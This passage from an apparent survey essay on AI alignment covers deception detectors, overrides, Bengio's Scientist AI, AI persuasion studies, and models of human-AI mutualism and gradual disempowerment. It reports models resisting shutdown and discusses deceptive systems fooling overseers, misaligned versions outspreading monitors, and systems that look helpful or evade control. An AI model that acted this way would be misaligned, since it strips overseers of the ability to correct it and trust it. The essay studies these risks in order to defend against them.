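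If people trust a system because its capabilities are limited, that reason for trust will disappear as models improve, and they will need to know whether the system is honest. METR's conclusion is therefore little reassurance about superhuman systems, even if it was right about the models of July 2026.

The review was only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during publication. Even so, people outside the company have to trust METR, which had to trust much of what Anthropic told it.

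### Safeguarding co-adaptation

Shen and colleagues discuss deceptive AI under "safeguarding co-adaptation", which means protecting people as they and AI systems change in response to each other. They propose intermediate goals that people can interpret, ways to override a system, internal signals that might reveal dishonesty, and training and monitoring tools for overseers.

Intermediate goals let people object before a plan is complete. An AI agent managing a hospital's drug supplies might list its steps as forecasting demand, comparing suppliers and placing orders. A pharmacist could then reject a plan to stop buying a rarely needed antidote. This helps when an honest system has misunderstood what the hospital wants. If the system is deceptive, the pharmacist also has to know that it is taking the steps it listed. Google's accidental experiment shows that a model's account of its work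 can improve without the work improving. The pharmacist could compare the list with independent records, such as invoices, if the system doesn't control those too.

Override mechanisms require much less understanding. But the pharmacist still has to know when to cancel an order, and she will see no reason to if the system has successfully deceived her. One remedy is to require human approval before any irreversible action, even when nothing looks suspicious. This limits the damage from deception that people discover late, but only if the person giving approval can judge what the action will do. Developers also cannot assume that the system will obey. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished objectives.

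Searching for internal signals responds most directly to the problem with tests. Shen and colleagues compare it to a polygraph, which measures responses such as pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. Researchers would look for patterns in an AI system's internal calculations that appear when it gives answers it represents as false. A detector based on these patterns could distinguish two systems that behave identically.

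Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of deceptive systems and 10 percent of honest ones. If the hospital starts from a 10 percent chance that its system is deceptive, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.4 percent, which no number of tests that the system can recognize as tests could do. A warning raises it to only 47 percent, so the hospital would still have to investigate. Running the same detector again would add much less, because a system that fooled it once would probably fool it again for the same reason.

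Those error rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because researchers need examples in which they already know that a model is lying. They usually create these by giving a model a false belief, a secret or a hidden goal. Taylor reports that techniques for finding hidden goals usually work on models designed to have them, when the models are aware of those goals. But Wen and colleagues found that a detector that worked on deliberately planted deception did not work on the misleading answers that models had learned to give from human feedback. Those answers may not have involved anything like a lie, since a model can learn to be convincing without representing its answer as false.

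The fourth proposal is to prepare overseers by having them practice in simulations and giving them tools that flag unusual behavior. Practice could help people resist a persuasive explanation or notice when a system always agrees with them. To prepare them for strategic deception, the simulations have to resemble what a real system would do, and the designers may not know what that is.

### Scientist AI

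The proposals above try to detect deception or limit its effects. Yoshua Bengio instead wants to build an AI system, called "Scientist AI", that would have no reason to deceive anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the design, holds that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. It proposes to keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and greatly limit the means to act. The system would predict what is true, without choosing its answers to influence what happens.

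Bengio and colleagues call such a system honest if its answers are calibrated and non-strategic. The probabilities it gives should depend on its starting assumptions and evidence, never on what would happen if people heard them. An honest system can still be wrong, and it can predict how a liar would behave without lying itself.

In the first of the design's three stages, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a website says that a supplement cures arthritis, an ordinary language model learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would record that this website made the claim on a certain date, and would treat "the supplement cures arthritis" as a separate statement that may be true or false. The website might have made the claim because the supplement works or because its maker paid for the claim, and the system would weigh these explanations against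 the rest of the evidence. A person could then ask whether the supplement works and get a probability rather than an imitation of what people say.

In the second stage, developers train Scientist AI's predictor on this fixed collection of data, and they must never reward it for the effects of its predictions. For example, a system that forecasts bank failures and is rewarded when its published forecasts come true could earn that reward by publishing alarming forecasts that cause customers to withdraw their money. Developers could add later events to the data for a future version, but they could not choose between versions based on how accurate each version's predictions proved after release.

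A commercial company would find this rule hard to follow. A company that keeps the version its customers like best, or the one whose published forecasts did best, selects for effects on the world even if its training program doesn't. Auditors would have to examine the company's decisions as well as its code.

The third stage is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how much the answer would raise the risk of specified harms compared with giving no answer. If the increase is above a threshold, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail relies on the same predictor, so it could fail if the predictor underestimated the danger of its own answers.

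Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument that such a predictor is unlikely. They group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply that share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If the share of dangerous predictors, *R*, is one in a million and training multiplies that share by a factor, *C*, of at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor would cause major harm only if it underestimated danger many times in a coordinated way, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

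Both claims depend on why predictors make mistakes. Suppose a harm requires 20 separate underestimates, and each has a 10 percent chance of happening by accident. If they are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. If one mistaken belief would cause all of them, the chance is about 10 percent. A shared cause can therefore coordinate the mistakes without any goal or reward. Bengio and colleagues include *C* to allow for accidental patterns in training, but nobody can measure *C* or *R* for a system that does not yet exist.

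The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they do not have a finished algorithm for it. Their safety argument does not cover harm from deliberate misuse, from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or from AI agents that other people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters because companies sell agents, and an agent could use honest predictions to pursue its goals.

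They also acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of hidden knowledge, where a system's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Scientist AI would have to list the statements behind a prediction and give a probability for each, and training would penalize explanations that did not support their conclusions. But the system might still hold information it could not put into words.

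### Which answers depend on human understanding

Most of these proposals require people to understand something, but only some require them to follow the system's reasoning. The table separates what people would have to understand from what they would have to take on trust.

| Proposal | What people must understand | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable intermediate goals | Each step, and how the steps fit together | That the system is taking the steps it lists |
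| Override mechanisms | When to intervene | That the system will obey |
| Internal signals | What a warning means and how often it is false | The detector, and that real deception resembles the examples behind it |
| Prepared overseers | What misleading behavior looks like | The simulations and monitoring tools |
| AI monitors that read a model's reasoning | The monitor's reports | The monitor, and that the reasoning reflects what the model does |
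| Scientist AI | The rules for training it, at least among auditors | The data, the assumptions in the mathematics, and the developers' compliance |

Intermediate goals depend most on comprehension, so they will probably fail first as the capability gap grows. Internal signals and AI monitors could still work on systems that nobody understands, if people had good reason to trust those signals and monitors. Scientist AI would shift much of the burden from its users to the experts who inspect its training. That could help because a person may be able to confirm that training never rewards a prediction's effects, even if she cannot follow the predictions. If the design worked, a track record would also become useful again, since the system would have no reason to behave differently during tests.

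A detector or monitor has a narrower job than the system it watches, and researchers can test it on deception they planted themselves, so people do not have to trust it blindly. But monitors are often advanced language models too, and may share blind spots with the models they watch. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude models included a review by Claude. A critical review could point people to a problem they can check, but a favorable one is weak evidence of safety because a deceptive model would probably write one too.

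## Who adapts to whom when AI is far more capable than people?

Someone who takes advice from an AI system every day may gradually come to want different things, even if the advice is honest. Supporters of bidirectional alignment expect people to change in this way, and hope that AI systems will adapt to people too. But an AI system that is far more capable than people will probably influence them far more than they influence it. Co-adaptation is then unlikely to stay good for people unless the AI's goals include their welfare or people keep some control over it. People also need a way to tell which changes in themselves are improvements, and nobody has found a satisfactory one.

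### Whose wants should a system serve if it can change them?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens to alignment when a system can change what a person wants. In its example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

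Their model extends a standard one, the Markov decision process, in which a system observes the state of the world *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward that depends on what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state *θ*, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function. An action can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

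*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Different versions of the same person can therefore score the same event differently. If no way of acting is best by every version's standards, somebody has to decide whose standards count.

In a small example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. The table gives the total score if the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

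| Steps | By Bob's original wants | By his wants at each moment | By his final wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

If the system does nothing, Bob doesn't change and the total is 0 in every column. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at that moment, the total after *n* steps of conspiracy theories is 100(*n* − 2), so converting him scores higher than doing nothing from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time have this incentive. Training on human feedback is closer to the last column, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

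Serving Bob's original wants avoids this problem, but it can fail too. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way and pull him back if he changed his mind. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible answers and found problems with all of them. Developers could have the system serve the wants a person would have had without it, but then it could not help the person improve those wants. They could forbid the system to alter how a person's wants develop, but in most of the examples this left it unable to do anything useful. They could make it consider only its next step, but it could still favor clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. They could treat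 one set of wants as correct, but they would need a way to choose it. The most cautious answer permits the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to not having the system at all, so in Bob's case it would again do nothing.

These examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each answer can fail, though not how often. But Carroll and colleagues assumed that designers already knew every version of Bob and how each action would change him, so better understanding between people and AI would not solve this problem. Most of the difficulties on the human side of alignment are different in this respect.

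AI's influence on people's values also affects proposals to keep retraining AI on their current values, such as the one by Mai and colleagues. Retraining keeps a system up to date with changes in people, including changes that the system caused. If a system has turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, that person will ask for more conspiracy theories in every new round of feedback.

The numbers don't measure whether a change is good, either. Suppose the system offers a child piano lessons, which she hates at first and later loves. Her scores could be identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of the lessons and object to the conspiracy theories. They would be relying on a judgment about music and conspiracy theories that isn't in the model.

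### How strongly AI changes minds now

AI systems can already change people's opinions in conversation more effectively than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI moved their ratings by about 13 points, champion debaters by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

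Go players improved by studying with superhuman programs, so the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a similar opportunity. For eight hours, the debaters practiced against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

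The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote messages of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. The debaters could learn what the AI was doing but could not type fast enough to match it. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

People were poor at filtering what the AI told them. The number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were almost no more likely to think a persuader had made things up when a larger share of its claims was inaccurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from experiments on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AI models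 could substantially raise or lower their belief in it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But developers could protect people with fairly little effort. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and later corrections could undo the effect.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) points the other way. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point compared with an ordinary chatbot. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Because chatbots can't force people into such conversations, the researchers concluded that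 survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

The two studies agree that one focused conversation can change someone's mind, but differ on how much such conversations are likely to matter in ordinary life, where people seldom discuss policy with a machine. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published that same November, Tadepalli (2026) argued that persuasion on the scale found in experiments has not appeared in the real world.

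This is good evidence that independent opinion is not about to collapse, but it is less reassuring about co-adaptation over many years. The eight-week experiment measured how much hidden arguments added to an ordinary chatbot's influence, not how the ordinary chatbot itself changed people. It also covered only one policy, whereas a person who consults an AI system about her work, health and children gives it many more chances to influence her. Neither study tested whether AI can change people's deeper values.

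People may also be more willing to adapt to AI than to each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI system's opinions are fixed, so they see little point in trying to change them. If people respond to AI this way on other subjects too, adaptation could become one-sided even when the system would have responded to criticism.

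### Limiting how far each side can shift

One way to keep adaptation under control is to limit how much either side may change. Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, the method that *Co-Alignment* tested on simulated partners, does this with a budget for each side. Training adds a penalty of

*λ* × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* measures how far a partner's behavior has moved from where it started, *τ* is the budget, and *λ* increases for as long as the partner exceeds the budget. *D* is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that in some situation, the simulated person at first says "north" half the time and "east" half the time. A shift to 60 and 40 percent gives a *D* of 0.02, and a shift to 90 and 10 percent gives 0.37. With a budget of 0.1, the smaller shift would be free and training would discourage the larger one.

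In the main test, an AI had to cross an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. It could see only the squares around it, while its simulated partner saw the whole map and sent short hints. When both adapted, the pair reached the goal in 85.5 percent of attempts, compared with 70.3 percent when only the AI adapted. But the comparison version also lacked an automated instructor and some other parts of the method, so mutual adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

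The 15 variants tested in the paper succeeded in only 3 to 16 percent of attempts, and the paper does not explain why this is so far below the main result. A variant with loose budgets succeeded in 16 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for one with tight budgets. If this held more generally, developers would have to choose between protecting people from large changes and getting the most out of the partnership.

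The method would also have to work differently with real people. The training program could adjust the simulated partner directly, but developers can't directly set a budget for how much a person changes. They could only measure how much users had changed and restrict what the AI does to them. Because a budget limits only the size of a change, it would restrict the child's piano lessons as much as Bob's conspiracy theories. If developers measured each year's change from the end of the previous year, many small, permitted changes could add up to a very large one.

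### Changing human values together with a superintelligence

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal that people's values change along with the AI's. They argue that people cannot simply impose their values on a superintelligence, because human feedback would be too poor to guide it and it might have no motive to keep learning from weaker teachers. They also see no reason for it to keep conventional human values. They expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and think people will need to adjust their own values to live with it.

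External oversight is one of two kinds of alignment in their plan. Automated tools look for places where the AI's values differ from people's, find the causes and correct them. These tools have to be interpretable so that people can follow what they find. Safeguards would change as AI develops and human ethics evolves, and people would have the last word, which the plan calls "human-centered ultimate decision".

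The other kind is intrinsic. Zeng and colleagues draw on the idea that human morality grew out of mammals' care for their young, which gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They would give an AI a sense of itself and of how its actions affect others, then the ability to infer what others think, and then empathy. Developers would have to do this early, while they can still control the system. They intend the AI to keep caring about weaker beings after it becomes more capable than they are.

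Each kind of alignment is meant to cover the other's weaknesses. A system needs outside limits because understanding people well can help it deceive them. It also needs motives of its own, since a system that only obeys outside limits may do harm in situations nobody foresaw. Combining the two is sensible, but Zeng and colleagues don't show that developers can build lasting empathy into a machine or confirm that they have succeeded. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a superintelligence will live in harmony with people.

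The final human decision is the hardest part to reconcile with the rest, because people would make it using values that the AI had helped to shape, and the oversight process is itself supposed to correct human biases. Their approval could be a result of the AI's influence, like Bob's requests for more conspiracy theories. Having the final decision still lets people refuse something that is plainly bad for them, but it protects them much less against a slow change that they have learned to like.

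In 2025 Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster proposed a narrower partnership, which they call co-improvement. Developers would build AI that does AI research with human researchers, so that both become more capable, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself. This gives people a practical role and a reason to keep learning, but it works only while they contribute something. If human researchers began to slow the work down, companies would be under pressure to leave them out, and the case for including them would have to be based on safety rather than speed.

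### Who judges a good change of values?

Budgets and super co-alignment could work together up to a point. A budget could slow changes in people's values, giving them time to notice and object, while people kept the right to decide which changes to accept. But a fixed budget would eventually stop the evolution of values that Zeng and colleagues want, and one that shifted along with people's values would prevent very little change. Neither proposal includes a test of whether a change is good.

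One possible test is how the change came about. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. The child who comes to love the piano by playing it has experienced what she is judging, whereas Bob may have believed false claims. This test gives sensible answers in everyday cases, but it requires that people can inspect the reasons. In the persuasion experiments, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and a superhuman system could give reasons that are much harder to check.

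Another possibility is to ask people whom the system hasn't influenced. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's wants would have developed without the system, which researchers can estimate using a comparison group. If people who used an AI adviser for five years came to value privacy much less than similar people who didn't, the second group could say whether they would welcome the same change. They might be wrong, since people often can't appreciate something before trying it, and there may soon be few people whom AI hasn't influenced. But unlike the users' own approval, their judgment would be independent of the system.

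### Does needing each other keep the relationship good?

Some people hope that people and AI will keep adapting to each other because they will need each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. Mohseni's argument against relying on mutualism has four premises, some better supported than others.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Mutualism lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI. | Definition |
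| People are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it is sufficiently aligned with them. | Result in the model |
| As AI grows more capable, people lose that leverage. | Assumption |
| The AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned versions reliably suffer for it. | Result in the model, if versions that keep more resources spread faster |

The first three premises imply that, as AI grows more capable, the relationship stays good for people only while the AI is sufficiently aligned. All four together imply that keeping it good also requires someone to reliably detect and penalize misaligned versions.

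The second premise comes from a model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If people get a share *x*, their payoff is

1 − *e*^(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, *s* becomes 4, and people reach the same payoff when 4*x* = 1. They need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

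The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's help. Let *κ* be what it can produce from all the resources at full productivity. It produces *κ*(1 − *x*) if it gives people a share *x* and they cooperate, and *κθ* if it does without them. An AI that places no value on human welfare therefore gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Since people need more than a quarter, both sides can be better off only if

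1/4 < 1 − *θ*, or *θ* < 0.75.

At an independence of 0.6, any share between 25 and 40 percent benefits both. At 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20 percent, which is too little for people. The AI's capability *κ* cancels out, so a more capable AI doesn't break the arrangement unless it also becomes more independent. (The limit of 0.75 also assumes that a quarter of the resources is enough to sustain the human labor and institutions that the AI uses. If they required 40 percent, the limit would be 0.6.)

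Even below the limit, bargaining could leave people worse off than before AI. It guarantees each side only what it would have if negotiations failed, and the AI could then compete with people for land and energy. Suppose that failed negotiations would leave people's payoff 40 percent below its pre-AI level, and that a tenth of the resources is enough to sustain their labor. An AI with an independence of 0.6 and almost all the bargaining power would offer them about 12 percent of the resources. They would accept, since refusing would be no better, and end up 40 percent worse off than before AI existed.

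The third premise, Mohseni's assumption that more capable AI will need people less, is the most open to doubt. It could hold if AI learned to do all human work and robots could build and maintain its computers. But if new tasks for people kept appearing, the AI might never become independent enough.

People could also have leverage if they could harm the AI's interests. If the AI were fully independent of people, they would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output to secure the quarter they need. If the damage they could do stayed the same while the AI's output grew tenfold, a threat to destroy half of that output would become a threat to destroy a twentieth. An AI that shared resources only because of a threat would be better off without people, so the relationship would no longer be mutualism.

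### How much alignment people would need

Without leverage, people depend on how much weight the AI gives to their welfare. Mohseni measures this with *α*, which runs from 0 for no weight to 1 for nothing else. For a fully independent AI, it has to be at least

*κx* ÷ (*κx* + *b*),

where *x* is the share people need and *b* is their payoff before AI. With *x* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.63, the minimum is about 0.28 when *κ* is 1, 0.80 when it is 10, and 0.98 when it is 100. The particular numbers depend on the units of measurement, but the minimum approaches 1 in any units. The reason is that a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with each resource it leaves to people. This depends on another assumption, that the AI's goal is insatiable. If it had a modest goal that it could fully achieve, it would need much less alignment to leave people enough.

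Keeping AI aligned is a separate problem from aligning it in the first place, because developers copy some versions and retire others. Suppose they favor versions that keep more of their resources, and that an aligned version leaves people 25 percent of its resources while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and take 40 percent of the resources of each one they catch, a misaligned version loses 20 percent on average. That is less than the 25 percent an aligned version gives up, so misaligned versions spread. If monitors catch 80 percent, the average loss is 32 percent and misaligned versions die out.

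But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection weakens as misaligned versions become more common. In this example, misaligned versions would take over once they made up more than about 22 percent of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside that population.

The model takes what people want as given, so it leaves out the problem Carroll and colleagues raised. An AI that could change what people want could make them content with a tenth of the resources. They would then report being better off than before AI, and the relationship would count as mutualism. So even a good result in the model is reassuring only if people have an independent reason to trust their own satisfaction.

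### Who keeps leverage, and gradual disempowerment

People as a whole may have bargaining power even if most individuals have none. If many groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls something scarce, such as advanced chips, can demand much more. People could then be better off on average than before AI, even though most were worse off.

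Institutions could change in a similar way. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this as gradual disempowerment. They argued that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they have relied on human labor and thinking, and that automation removes this reason. Mohseni compares this to governments that depend little on taxes from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Without any AI seizing power, a company could replace its staff and a ministry its analysts, each for sensible reasons, until the institutions had little need to respond to the people they were set up to serve.

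People could each adapt well to AI and still lose influence collectively. An official who learns to work smoothly with an AI adviser has adapted as bidirectional alignment requires. If every official does the same, the ministry may no longer need them. The framework includes adaptation by society, so it has room for this problem, but training and explanations for individual users will not solve it.

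### Objections to the argument

Very unequal partners sometimes stay together in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, were once free-living organisms and now live inside much larger hosts. Mohseni argues that such partners survive because the stronger one still needs them or controls their reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and cars came into use. Domesticated animals have often become numerous, but few people would want to be in their position.

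Another objection is that AI could make the economy so large that looking after people would cost almost nothing. Mohseni agrees that this lowers the degree of alignment people need. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, for instance, near-perfect alignment would no longer be necessary. But an AI that placed no value on people would still lose something by leaving them resources, so the low cost alone would not give it a reason to leave them any.

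A third possibility is that an independent AI would leave people alone. If it wanted nothing they had, the relationship would no longer be mutual, but people would be no worse off than before if they failed to reach an agreement with it. Mohseni accepts this, and it is an important limit on the argument. The danger returns if the AI and people compete for the same land, energy and materials, as they would if its goals were insatiable.

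Law might protect people even if they had no economic value, as it protects retired people who live on their savings. But it would be hard to enforce. If people could no longer impose serious penalties on AI, other AI systems would have to uphold the law, or AI would have to obey it without being forced. Either way, people would again depend on how well AI was aligned. This is a strong objection to replacing alignment with law, but a weaker one to using law while people still have leverage. Mohseni recommends using it then to make binding commitments, before AI becomes independent.

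### Could evolution favor AI that helps people?

Mohseni's model shows how competition between AI systems could remove alignment, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how it could also produce alignment, at least for a time. In Lo and Zhao's model, families of related AI systems compete to multiply. Some members of a family use part of their resources to help people, while others use all of theirs to copy themselves. Helping slows a family's growth, and its rivals benefit from a thriving human population even if they don't help, so mutual benefit alone gives no family a reason to help.

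But related systems also tend to fail together, because they share the same software and data centers. If people prefer to restore the ones that helped them, helping works like insurance. Suppose that in a normal year each helper leaves 2 copies and each selfish system leaves 3. In a year with a shared failure, people restore the helpers, which leave 1 copy each, and the selfish systems disappear. If a fraction *f* of the family are helpers and failures happen in 10 percent of years, the family's average long-run growth rate is

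0.9 × ln(3 − *f*) + 0.1 × ln(*f*).

A family of systems grows fastest when its share of helpers, *f*, is 0.3, and a family with no helpers eventually disappears. Families with some helpers become more common even if none of their systems care about people or represent them at all.

The insurance loses its value if selfish systems can recover too. In this example, the best fraction of helpers falls to zero once selfish systems leave an average of 0.25 copies after a failure, whether they repair themselves or people restore them by mistake. Lo and Zhao therefore find that selection favors alignment only while AI depends on people for restoration and people can tell which systems have helped them.

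Both conditions may weaken. Families of AI systems can evolve to repair themselves, and the number of systems can grow to exceed what people can restore. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefits. As fewer people check, fewer systems help, which leaves people with less reason to check. Even if some systems still help, there may be too few to keep the human population from declining. If AI can't restore itself at all, however, human decline weakens AI too, and under the model's assumptions this stops AI from driving people to extinction.

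These results are theoretical, and AI companies choose which systems to copy through a far more deliberate process than natural selection. People therefore have more control than the basic model suggests, so Lo and Zhao also consider the effects of restricting systems that people judge to be selfish. If the penalties are too weak, selfish behavior remains advantageous. If they are too strong and the judgments are unreliable, the most successful systems may be the ones that look helpful or evade control. Any alignment established this way erodes after the restrictions end, unless people keep favoring the systems that help them.
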